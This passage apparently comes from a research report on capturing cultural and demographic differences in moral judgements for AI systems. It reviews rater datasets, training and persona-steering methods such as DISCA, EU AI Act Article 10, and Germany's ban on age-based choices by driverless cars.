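| D3 | Offensiveness of comments | 4,309 | 21 (residence) | 795 (18%) |
| Severity | How upsetting harmful topics are | 1,416 | 8 (residence) | 159 (11%) |
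| PRISM | Safety of chatbot replies | 1,303 | 69 (birth), 34 (residence) | 91 (7%) |
| CREHate | Hatefulness of posts | 1,039 | 5 (nationality) | 71 (7%) |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | 50 (birth), 2 (residence) | None listed |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 16 (longest residence) | 12 (2%) |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 10 (birth), 22 (residence) | 8 (2%) |
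| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot replies | 119 | 2 (residence) | None listed |

Because raters from different cultures may also differ in age and gender, Saakyan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's general severity + item's general severity + chance

The researchers added terms for the rater's age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity, and then a term for the rater's cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The full model in effect compares Latin Americans with Europeans of the same age, gender and ethnicity. They tested whether adding the zone improved the model's fit by more than chance would.

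It did so in six of the eight datasets. In DIVE, the zone predicted ratings by itself but not after the researchers accounted for age, gender and ethnicity. All of DIVE's raters live in Britain or the United States, and their ethnicity probably carries much of the same information as their birthplace.

The effect of culture was small. Adding raters' cultural zone to the model reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 4.6% across the eight datasets, or 2.7% without CulturalFrames. The reduction in CulturalFrames was 18.5%, but raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so the model could not cleanly distinguish stricter raters from worse images.

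An effect that is small on average can still matter for particular items. To find such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the Inglehart–Welzel map into four quadrants. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. The same division was also used in 2025 for Community Alignment, another dataset intended to represent a plurality of values. The researchers looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In one example, all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant objected to a comment attacking the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did.

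About 10% of items met this test in most of the datasets. This is a share of all the items that at least two quadrants judged, although the article's conclusion describes it as the share of unsafe items that were missed. Some of these items are chance findings, because Saakyan and colleagues required only three raters per quadrant. Two groups of three raters drawn from the same evenly divided population would appear to disagree in this way about 22% of the time. A stricter threshold reduced the share to about 3%, and Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate.

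### Older people and people without internet access

Most of these datasets include older people, but outside D3 only about 6% of raters belong to the oldest age group. The two datasets that list no one in that group may have counted older people in the next younger one. A group that starts at 50 or 55 also includes both people who are still working and people in their eighties, but the decline in working memory that Cho and Gutchess offer as an explanation would apply mainly to the oldest.

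Davani and colleagues required at least 15% of the raters in each region to be aged 50 or over. Going by their figures for individual countries, they reached only 13% in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. In Ghana, six of the 164 raters were 50 or over. All participants also reported a high level of English, which in many countries goes with better schooling. These six raters therefore probably differ from most Ghanaians their age in English and schooling, as well as in access to a survey website.

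PRISM covers many countries but does not allow comparisons between them. Its 1,303 raters were born in 69 countries, an average of 19 per country, and the 91 oldest raters average little more than one per country. The raters also had no question in common, because each rated their own conversation with a chatbot.

Classifying raters by country of birth can make a dataset look more culturally diverse than it is, because a rater born in Nigeria who now lives in London may judge differently from people who still live in Nigeria. Saakyan and colleagues still prefer country of birth to country of residence as a sign of cultural background, and in PRISM country of birth predicted safety ratings slightly better than residence did.

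The major datasets in these audits relied on websites and online platforms, so they contain no answers from people without internet access, and post-stratification cannot supply those answers. Researchers have to interview these people in person, as in the studies of the Yali and of Tseltal-speaking farmers.

### What full coverage would cost

No published dataset comes close to covering every combination of country, age and gender with answers to life-or-death dilemmas. Covering the 42 countries of the trolley study, with five age bands and two genders, would require

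42 × 5 × 2 = 420 groups.

With 100 answers from each group, every dilemma would need 42,000 answers. The standard error of a group's percentage is largest when the group is evenly divided:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

With 42,000 answers, the 95% margin of error would be about ±10 points for one group and ±14 for the difference between two. That would be only just enough to show a gap as large as the 15 points between older and younger adults in McNair and colleagues' first experiment. Halving the margins would take 168,000 answers.

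By comparison, D3 has about 34 ratings per comment. Its raters typically took 13 minutes to rate 40 comments. At that speed, collecting 42,000 answers for each dilemma would take about 230 hours of raters' time, and a thousand dilemmas would take about 230,000 hours. Dilemmas also take longer to read than comments.

Some groups would be much harder to recruit than others. In D3, 3.7% of Ghanaian raters were 50 or over and 33% were women. If women also made up 33% of the older raters, a developer would need to recruit about 8,000 Ghanaians in the same way to find 100 women aged 50 or over.

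Merging groups reduces the cost, but it can also remove the differences that the developer wants to represent.

| Design | Groups | Answers per dilemma | What merging may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups separate | 420 | 42,000 | Nothing between these groups |
| Three age bands | 252 | 25,200 | Changes within the wider bands |
| Men and women together | 210 | 21,000 | Women's stronger rejection of direct harm |
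| Four cultural quadrants instead of countries | 40 | 4,000 | Differences between countries in a quadrant |

The middle age bands are probably the safest to merge. In Arutyunova and colleagues' Russian sample, acceptance of sacrifice changed mainly between the teens and the late twenties, and any effect of memory decline should appear late in life. A single band from about 30 to 60 would keep younger and older people separate. Merging men and women may hide little in cases like Switch but more in cases like Footbridge, if adults resemble the Italian adolescents, whose judgements differed by gender only when the dilemma involved pushing someone.

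Merging countries saves the most but also hides the most variation. Saakyan and colleagues warn that a single quadrant can contain countries as different as those of the Confucian and Orthodox European zones. In the survey with random samples, support for pulling the switch differed by 11 percentage points between China (Confucian) and Russia (Orthodox European), so a merged figure would not describe either country.

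One compromise is to keep all 420 groups but collect only ten answers from each, or 4,200 per dilemma. Every country would then have 100 answers and every age band 840. A statistical model would estimate the view of older Ghanaian women, for example, from the answers of other Ghanaians, other older people and other women. This works only if age and gender make about the same difference in every country. Saakyan and colleagues found clear evidence against that assumption in D3 and none in the other seven datasets. But D3 is by far the largest and the only one that balanced age and gender within each culture, so the effect may have gone undetected in the others.

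Developers could also save money by putting a dilemma to every group only when the groups seem likely to disagree about it. Saakyan and colleagues trained small language models to identify comments the quadrants disagreed on. The better one had an F1 score of 0.72, on a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.67. The models they tested also could not reliably predict how each quadrant would rate a comment, so they cannot yet replace missing raters. For now, a pilot survey of a few people from each country would probably be a better way to choose the dilemmas.

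## Experiments in training or steering models to reproduce group differences

A developer who had answers from every group, and a record of who gave them, would still need a training method that uses the record. Researchers have tried modelling individual voters, fine-tuning on national surveys and steering models with personas. Most of these methods brought a model closer to people's average answers, but there is less evidence that the models learned what distinguishes one group from another.

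### Why diverse data are not enough

Suppose that 90% of the answers to a dilemma come from country A, where 70% of people choose an option, and 10% come from country B, where 40% do. The pooled share is

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%.

A model that chose the option 67% of the time would be off by 3 percentage points for A and by 27 for B. A model that always gave the most likely answer would choose the option every time, which would leave out the 30% of people in A who disagree and contradict the majority in B.

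More data in the same proportions would leave the share at 67%. Equal numbers of answers from each country would give 55%, which is 15 points off for both, and the most likely answer would still contradict B's majority. No single percentage fits both countries, so the model's output has to depend on which country a question is about. The existing data from B may already be enough for this. In a pool of 10,000 answers, 1,000 would come from B, enough to estimate its 40% to within about 3 points if the developer kept the country labels.

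### Shared preferences and different trade-offs

The data also need to record how strongly each country favours a side. Countries in the Moral Machine experiment differed mainly in the strength of their preferences, and strength matters when two preferences conflict.

A logit choice model shows why. It gives each option a score by adding up weights for its features, and then turns the difference between two scores into a probability with the logistic function σ, as in preference training. Take a choice between two elderly people and one child. The pair gains the weight for one extra life, and the child gains the weight for youth. With invented weights of 0.8 per extra life and 0.6 for youth, the probability of saving the pair is

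σ(0.8 − 0.6) = σ(0.2) = 0.55.

With weights of 0.5 and 0.9, it is

σ(0.5 − 0.9) = σ(−0.4) = 0.40.

| Choice | Weights 0.8 and 0.6 | Weights 0.5 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Two elderly people or one: two saved | 69% | 62% |
| One child or one elderly person: child saved | 65% | 71% |
| Two elderly people or one child: two saved | 55% | 40% |

Both groups prefer to save more people and to save the young, but their majorities disagree about whether to save the pair or the child. A model trained only on the simpler choices, with each group's majority answer as the label, would learn no difference between the groups.

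Real countries also differ in which preference is stronger. Ng and Kasneci list scores from the Moral Machine's website, which assigns 0 to the country with the weakest preference on each attribute and 1 to the country with the strongest. The United States scores 0.68 for sparing more people and 0.63 for sparing the young, while Mexico scores 0.53 and 0.68. Japan scores 0.00 and 0.28, and China 0.21 and 0.10. American respondents cared more about numbers and less about youth than Mexican respondents did, and Chinese respondents differed from Japanese respondents in the same way. These scores cannot serve as weights in the formula, because the website rescales each attribute separately.

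Random answers pull a group's percentages toward 50% and shrink its weights toward zero. The ratio between two weights is safer to compare, because random answers shrink both by roughly the same proportion.

### A vote among 1.3 million modelled people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine's data to automate decisions in life-or-death dilemmas. They intended their system as a last resort, for emergencies in which a car has no technical solution and the law does not settle what it should do.

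The researchers used 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million visitors to estimate 23 weights for each visitor, covering the 20 types of character, the total number of characters, whether they were passengers and whether they were crossing legally. The formula resembles the logit model but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic function. They then averaged all the visitors' weights into one set, so that a car could score its options in a split second. They also proved that many common voting rules, if applied to the preferences that the averaged model describes, would accept the highest-scoring option as a winner, so designers would not have to agree on which of those rules to use.

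Averaging people's weights can lead to a different decision from a majority vote. Suppose two people lean toward saving the pair, each with a score difference of 0.6, and a third strongly favours the child, with a difference of −1.5. The average is −0.1, so the car saves the child, although two of the three people would usually have saved the pair.

The system matched the modelled vote in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures measure how well the averaged model agrees with the individual models behind it, not how well the individual models predict visitors' choices. Those predictions may be unreliable, because the method estimated 23 weights for each visitor from about 14 choices. In simulations where the true weights were known, models fitted to 30 choices per person picked the right winner 84% of the time with 10 features and 75% with 20. Noothigattu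 and colleagues acknowledge that 14 choices may be too few, and that people may object to a car that considers gender or profession at all.

The system's main limitation for this report's question is that it uses one set of weights for the whole world. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a small number of models might summarise the voters more accurately than a single one. These models could group people by their answers rather than by nationality, which would fit the evidence that people of the same country, age and gender often disagree. But the developer would still need a way to choose a model for a given street.

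*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the step from describing preferences to automating decisions. It notes that Awad had called the website's original purpose purely descriptive, but that he and two colleagues then proposed using the data to make decisions.

### Learning about individuals and groups together

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses each person's answers to help estimate the weights of others, because each person gave few answers. Its hierarchical model assumes that a group has an average weight for each feature and that members' own weights are scattered around that average. It estimates the average, the scatter and every member's weights at the same time. It also estimates which weights are correlated, so evidence of how someone values infants helps to estimate how they value pregnant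 women.

A simplified calculation with one weight shows the effect. Suppose that the group's average weight for youth is 0.6 and that members' true weights vary around it with a variance of 0.25. One member's few answers suggest a weight of −0.4, but this estimate has an error variance of 0.75. The share of trust that the model gives to the member's own answers is

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25,

and its estimate for that member is

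0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.35.

The member seems to favour older people, but the model predicts a preference for the young. This is the best guess if people who give such answers are usually ordinary members who clicked carelessly, but it is wrong for a member who really does favour older people. With ten times as many answers, the error variance would fall to 0.075 and the estimate to about −0.17, which correctly indicates a preference for older people. The method therefore understates variation within a group most when it has few answers from each person.

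To test the model, the researchers drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 Moral Machine visitors and used each person's first eight answers to predict the other five. Accuracy rose steadily with sample size. A version that treated each person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to help predict another's. The model's uncertainty also seemed to reflect real difficulty, since 1,727 American visitors took longer over dilemmas for which it predicted a nearly even choice.

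The test put everyone in a sample into a single group, whatever their country. It shows that learning from other people helps, but it didn't test whether learning from compatriots helps more. The researchers did fit the model to one country as an illustration, using 99 visitors from Denmark.

### Fine-tuning on national surveys

The voting system and the hierarchical model work only on dilemmas with a fixed list of features, whereas a language model can take any question. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) tried to teach GPT-2, a small English-language model from 2019, about national differences by fine-tuning it on two surveys. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries about 19 topics such as divorce and euthanasia, and a Pew survey covered eight topics in 40 countries.

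They turned each respondent's answer into a sentence of the form "A person in [Country] believes [Topic] is [Moral rating]" and trained the model to predict the next word. To measure the model's moral rating of a topic, they compared the probabilities it gave to opposite endings, such as "right" and "wrong", and averaged over five such pairs. They correlated these scores with the average survey rating for each combination of topic and country. Each test used data left out of training, which was either some of the combinations, whole countries or whole topics.

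The last column of the table shows how fine-tuning affected the model's correlation with a separate set of moral ratings by 234 English speakers. The correlation was 0.80 before fine-tuning.

| Survey | Left out of training | Correlation before | Correlation after | Match with English speakers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Some combinations | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| World Values Survey | 11 countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
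| World Values Survey | 4 topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pew | Some combinations | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pew | 8 countries | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Pew | 2 topics | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The gains for countries left out of training are weaker evidence than they appear that a model has learned how countries differ. A model could get a high correlation by learning which acts people nearly everywhere condemn more than others and giving every country the same answers. This is harder to do on the test with four unseen World Values Survey topics, where the correlation reached only 0.51. The Pew test left out just two topics, so correctly guessing which one people disapprove of more could account for much of the 0.73 correlation.

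Training the model on data from many countries made it worse at representing the English speakers' norms in all six tests. Ramezani and Xu interpret this as a trade-off between capturing norms across countries and capturing those of English speakers. Some of the loss may instead come from a difference in wording, because the training sentences always named a country and the questions about English speakers' norms did not. Either way, a developer who adjusts a model for new populations should retest it on the population it served before.

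The training data contained individual answers, so the model could in principle have learned how much people in a country disagree. But Ramezani and Xu tested it only against national averages, and they acknowledge that an average reduces a country's range of views to a single number.

Ramezani and Xu also found stereotypes in the much larger GPT-3 before any fine-tuning. It rated acts such as political violence and a man beating his wife as more acceptable in non-Western and poorer countries than survey respondents there did. This may be because much of the English text about a country comes from outsiders. Fine-tuning on surveys may correct such errors, but they warn that someone could use the same technique to implant stereotypes.

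### Training on whole distributions of answers

In 2025, two teams trained models to predict the percentage of a group that would choose each answer. Training of this kind needs a measure of how far the predicted percentages are from the real ones. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the share of people who choose an answer and q is the model's prediction, it is the sum over all answers of

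p × ln(p ÷ q).

In country B, 40% choose the option and 60% reject it. The table shows the divergence for three predictions.

| Predicted share choosing the option | Divergence | Model's likeliest answer matches B's majority? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | Yes |
| 67% (the pooled share) | 0.15 | No |
| 1% | 1.18 | Yes |

The prediction of 1% gets the majority right but is by far the worst of the three, because 40% of the country holds the minority view. Training a model to score well on this measure therefore discourages the exaggerated certainty that many models show on Moral Machine dilemmas. It also requires only published percentages, not individual records.

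*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) applied this idea to national results from the World Values Survey. It adjusted the probabilities that a model gives to the first word fragment of each answer until they resembled the percentages of people in a country who chose each answer. The results were positive, but even the best models were far from perfect, especially on questions that the training data did not cover. The researchers advise against using language models to simulate survey results for now, even with this training.

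*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, SubPOP, with 3,362 questions and 70,000 pairings of a subgroup with its answers. Fine-tuning on it reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement extended to surveys and subgroups that were not in the training data. This is consistent with the more cautious study, because even a 46% reduction leaves more than half of the gap, and a model can improve a good deal on new questions and still be a poor substitute for asking people.

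Both teams trained on opinion surveys, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for dilemmas about who should die. A national distribution also doesn't show which people hold each view. If 40% of a country would push the large person off the footbridge, the share could be 55% among young adults and 25% among older ones. A developer who wanted to reproduce that difference would need separate percentages for each age group, which brings back the problem of small samples.

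### A reward model for each group

Developers who use preference training could instead fit a separate reward model to each group's choices between replies. Suppose that 60 raters come from one country, where 90% prefer reply A to reply B, and 40 come from another, where 15% do. Overall, 60 of the 100 prefer A, so a single reward model would score A about 0.41 higher. Separate models would give

ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 2.20

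for the first country and

ln(0.15 ÷ 0.85) = −1.73

for the second. The single model's mild preference for A turns out to combine a strong preference for A with a strong preference for B.

The developer could then train a version of the language model for each country. A cheaper option is to keep one model, have it write several replies, and select the one that the local reward model scores highest. Both methods may lose the minority's preference. A system that always picks the highest-scoring reply will give the first country reply A every time, although 10% of its raters preferred B. To preserve the split, the developer would have to select replies in proportion to their predicted support.

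Training separate models also divides the data, so a country with few raters would get an unreliable reward model, and dividing the raters further by age and gender would make this worse. As in the hierarchical model, a developer could estimate a shared score plus an adjustment for each group, and keep the adjustment small where data are scarce. But this would pull the estimates for the smallest groups toward those of the majority. Published tests of group-specific rewards on life-or-death dilemmas seem to be rare, so how well any of these versions works in practice is unclear.

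### Steering with a panel of personas

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* that the countries whose preferences are furthest from a model's defaults usually have the least data and computing power to correct it. Their method, DISCA, was first released in May 2026. It requires no training or other changes to the model, only the scores that the model gives to each possible answer.

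For each country, DISCA uses four persona prompts in the local language. Three describe young, middle-aged and older people, and one describes the country as a whole, all based on World Values Survey data. The model judges each dilemma as each persona and once without a persona, with the options in both orders. DISCA then moves the model's score toward the average of the four personas' scores.

The reason for looking at disagreement is statistical. Let S be the shift that would bring the model's score to the country's true preference, let v be the variance of the personas' errors, and let N be the number of personas. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the best fraction of the personas' suggested shift to apply is

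S² ÷ (S² + v ÷ N).

With S = 1 and four personas, the fraction is 0.8 when v is 1 and 0.5 when v is 4. The model should move less when the personas disagree more. But all four personas come from the same model, so they may share a stereotype about the country. Their errors would then not average out, and close agreement would make a wrong answer look reliable.

In practice S is unknown, so DISCA instead tries many small random adjustments around the personas' average and favours those that do not move away from any persona's view. It does this twice and keeps the adjustment only to the extent that the two runs agree. Finally, it pulls each decision toward a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

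Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA on seven open models, using 310 MultiTP dilemmas for each of 20 countries. The table shows the distance from human answers on six attributes, where lower is better. The last column shows the correlation between the steered model's six preferences and the human ones, averaged over countries.

| Model | Distance before | Distance after | Countries improved | Correlation after |
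|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Magistral-Small | 0.40 | 0.35 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.58 | 0.47 | 20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.36 | 17 | 0.45 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.64 | 0.57 | 17 | −0.35 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 14 | 0.46 |

For Phi-4, the average gap per attribute fell from about 19 percentage points to 14. Simply describing the country's values in a prompt had almost no effect on this model. Llama improved in every country, but coin flips would probably still match people's answers more closely than it does. It also remained poor at predicting which of the six preferences people hold most strongly.

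### What the panel does and does not reproduce

A control experiment raises doubts about whether DISCA reproduces national differences. Dao-Sy and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models the profile of the wrong country, either a random one or the most distant one. With the smaller model, the wrong profile increased the distance from human answers by only 0.001 to 0.003, while DISCA had reduced it by at least 0.067. Nearly all of the smaller model's improvement therefore did not depend on which country the personas described.

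With the larger model, the wrong profile increased the distance by about 0.02, and only the result for the most distant country was clearly more than chance. The benefit of steering this model was also uncertain, because DISCA reduced the distance by 0.07 compared with a separate run without personas, but by less than 0.01 compared with the unsteered scores from the same runs.

A likely explanation is that the distance measure penalises firm answers, and averaging several personas makes a model less certain whatever the country. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain could come from making decisions less extreme, without any cultural information.

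The running average has a similar effect. By the last of a country's 310 dilemmas, it receives 93% of the weight and the current dilemma only 7%. It also combines decisions about all six attributes, so a choice between a child and a pensioner depends partly on earlier choices between humans and pets. This may help estimate a country's overall preferences, but it would be a strange way to decide a single case.

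The part of the method that responds to disagreement contributed almost nothing. Removing the random adjustments slightly improved the results for all seven models. A plain average of the personas, combined with the same running average, also did slightly better than the full method on the two Qwen2.5 models.

The models' answers moved further from those of some countries. Their distance from German answers rose from 0.26 to 0.35 with Magistral and from 0.31 to 0.42 with Qwen2.5-7B. Both models had started closer to German answers than to those of most other countries, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

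The method can also override groups within a country. On about half of the dilemmas, at least one of the four personas ended up worse off by DISCA's own scoring. Three of the personas represent age groups, but the human target was a single national figure for each attribute, so the experiment cannot show whether the "older" persona answers as older people do. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn against treating the personas as real people, and they suggest that a system should abstain or refer the decision to someone else when the personas strongly disagree.

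### Fitting a chosen group of decision-makers

In medical triage, a developer may not want to reproduce a nation's judgements. A hospital could instead follow its ethics committee, its senior clinicians or a panel that includes patients. Heydari and colleagues found that laypeople and clinicians favour different policies, so the choice of group affects the result. Whether a hospital may choose whose judgements to copy is a separate legal and ethical question.

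Modelling people's judgements is easier in a small, known group, because each member can answer many questions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom compared as many as 100 pairs of options. Models of the individual voters predicted about 90% of their choices. This is stronger evidence than the voting system's 98.2%, because it compares the models with people's real answers.

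An earlier kidney project they discuss was less closely tied to the people responsible. Researchers asked 289 Mechanical Turk workers to compare eight types of patient, and used the resulting weights to break ties between plans that would give the same number of people a transplant. Noothigattu and colleagues object to using these weights as measures of social benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, they don't necessarily value the young patient nine times as much. They may agree on which patient to prefer but consider the difference small.

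*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models can learn such judgements from a small set of human decisions. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the patient who drank less alcohol much less often than people did, but afterwards they did so about as often. They also became less likely to choose patients with fewer dependents, in line with the human answers. Fine-tuning made the models better at predicting the same population's decisions.

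The original models always chose between the two patients, but after fine-tuning, a substantial share of their answers were indecisive because the human data included indecisive answers. Forcing a choice would have erased this information. In a triage aid, an undecided answer could be a signal to hold a lottery or ask a doctor.

Decision-makers' inconsistency limits how accurately any such model can predict their choices. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual choice about one time in eight on pairs that divided opinion, so a model that always predicted the usual choice would be wrong that often. A model that matched a doctor's recorded answers more closely than that would probably have memorised some of the doctor's lapses.

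## Legal rules and arguments on following local judgements

A model that reproduced local judgements perfectly might still be unlawful to use, or wrong to follow. European Union law will soon require some developers to use data that suit the place where a system operates. German law forbids driverless cars from acting on the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine data.

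### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 places strict duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 10(4), the data they use to train and test these systems must take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. For example, software that learned to rank patients in Stockholm might underestimate the danger of a fever in a region with malaria.

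The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act. It deletes the fifth paragraph of Article 10 and rewords the first and sixth, but leaves the fourth unchanged. It also postpones the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes in its own *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

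| System | Status under the Act | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks emergency patients | High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device with an AI safety component that needs outside assessment | High-risk because of the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car | High-risk, but under separate vehicle rules | Does not apply directly |
| General chatbot | Usually not high-risk | Does not apply unless the developer intends a high-risk use |

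Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt until someone changes their design significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars because the Act exempts several kinds of product, including motor vehicles, from most of its requirements. The European Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain later rules for vehicles. The duty to use locally suitable data may therefore eventually apply to driverless cars through rules that the Commission hasn't yet written.

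Even for a triage aid, it is unclear whether the fourth paragraph covers moral judgements. "Behavioural" most naturally refers to what people do, such as how long they wait before calling an ambulance. A lawyer could argue that residents' views of fair treatment are also part of the setting, but this argument is untested because no developer has yet had to comply. Even if it succeeded, Article 10 provides no way to choose whose views to collect. A hospital in Marseille could use the judgements of its own doctors, its patients, the city's residents or people across France. Article 10 also sets no sample size and no rule for handling disagreement among local people.

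According to the European Commission's page on *Article 42*, the law presumes that a high-risk system meets the fourth paragraph if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the specific setting of use. But this doesn't determine which data reflect the setting's morals. The fourth paragraph also governs data rather than decisions, so a developer could collect local judgements and then build a system that overrides them.

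Developers might sometimes have to override local judgements. Another paragraph of Article 10 requires them to look for and correct biases that could harm people's health, infringe their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Suppose that residents near a hospital would rather save fit patients than disabled ones with the same prospects. Data that recorded this preference would reflect the setting, but the developer would probably still have to correct for it.

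The 2026 amendments also add Article 4a, which allows developers to process sensitive data, such as raters' ethnicity and religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Representing a population's opinions is a different purpose, so a developer who wanted a lasting record of which religious groups gave which answers would probably need another legal basis, such as the raters' explicit consent.

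### The German ban on distinctions by age

Germany addressed the dilemmas more directly. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers and others, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out twenty rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, which agrees with the Moral Machine's respondents. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction in unavoidable accidents by personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution.

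In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge considered a car that must hit either a child or an older person. He said the car should not decide by characteristics such as age, because human dignity is inviolable.

The commission drew on a 2006 judgment about a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats those sacrificed as mere instruments. The commission considered a car's programming different in that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It reasoned that a rule to minimise casualties could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared such a rule with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify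 beforehand.

An invented example shows why a rule about numbers might pass this test when a rule about age would not. Suppose that in each of 100 accidents, a car must kill either one person or five. If the cars choose at random, about 300 of the 600 people die. If they always spare the five, 100 die. For someone equally likely to be any of the 600, the risk of dying falls from one in two to one in six. Now suppose that in each of 100 accidents, a car must kill either a child or an elderly person. Choosing at random kills about 50 of each, and always sparing the child kills 100 elderly people. The total is the same, but the risk to elderly people doubles.

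The rule about numbers passes less easily than the example suggests. It could leave a person who usually walks alone worse off, because that person is more often the one than one of the five. The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. It therefore wrote in Rule 9 only that programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

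The ban on weighing personal characteristics became law in Germany. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the government's bill on autonomous driving, required an accident-avoidance system that gives no weight to personal characteristics when a threat to human life is unavoidable. The explanatory notes list age among these characteristics and cite the constitutional guarantees of dignity and life. Parliament passed an amended version the same year, and the ban is now in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. According to the text on the official website Gesetze im Internet, a vehicle counts as autonomous only if it has the equipment that section 1e prescribes, so the ban is not optional for manufacturers.

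Awad and colleagues point out that rule 9 clashes with the preference for sparing children. They warn that policymakers will have to explain the rule and will face a strong backlash the first time a driverless car sacrifices a child, but they don't conclude that Germany should change it.

The conflict between legal rules and public judgements about age may be smaller than it looks. Most of Diederich and colleagues' German respondents and Bigman and Gray's American and British respondents did not favour the young when they did not have to choose by age.

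A state that licensed cars to choose by age would also be making a public statement. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) argues in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?") that if the law lets algorithms make life-and-death decisions, people could take this as approval of the idea that lives have unequal worth. A driver who swerves away from a child in a split second makes no such statement about older people.

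### The case for following local judgements

Someone can argue that a car in Japan should follow Japanese judgements without believing that surveys reveal moral truth. The argument can rest on three premises, but each supports less than it seems to.

The argument for following local judgements begins with the claim that people who bear a risk should have a say in how others distribute it. A manufacturer's engineers in California don't walk on Osaka's streets, so it seems wrong for them to decide alone which of Osaka's pedestrians to endanger. This is a good reason to consult the people at risk, but a survey is only one way to do so. Germans had a say through their elected parliament, which chose a rule that ignores age. Surveys also miss many of the people at risk. Young children don't answer them, and few of the Moral Machine's respondents were old.

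The next premise is that a rule needs acceptance to be legitimate. Awad and colleagues argue, more practically, that agreement among ethicists would be useless if citizens rejected the result and refused to use driverless cars. Suppose these cars would prevent 500 deaths a year if everyone used them, and an unpopular rule keeps a tenth of drivers from switching. If the benefit is proportional to use, 50 more people die each year. That could easily exceed the number of deaths in genuine dilemmas, although Awad and colleagues say the frequency of such dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate. But people can accept a rule that isn't their first choice. They obey speed limits they would have set differently, and a government can try to explain an unpopular rule before abandoning it.

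The last premise is that no country's judgements have a privileged status. If American engineers have no special insight into whether age should matter, they shouldn't apply their answer in other countries. This premise supports humility about one's own view, but it doesn't make every other country's view right for that country. It is equally compatible with a rule that all the affected countries negotiate together.

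The argument for following local judgements is strongest when the people who bear a risk are informed, have had a real chance to debate a rule, and have accepted it. An outsider then needs a strong reason to impose a different one. Most of the data that a developer could use today fall well short of this, because they record quick individual choices made without debate.

### Objections and replies

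The fact that most people in a place would spare the child doesn't show that a car there ought to spare the child. That conclusion is a moral claim, and it needs a further premise, for example that cars ought to do what most local people prefer. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume. Awad and colleagues likewise concede that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of ethical policy.

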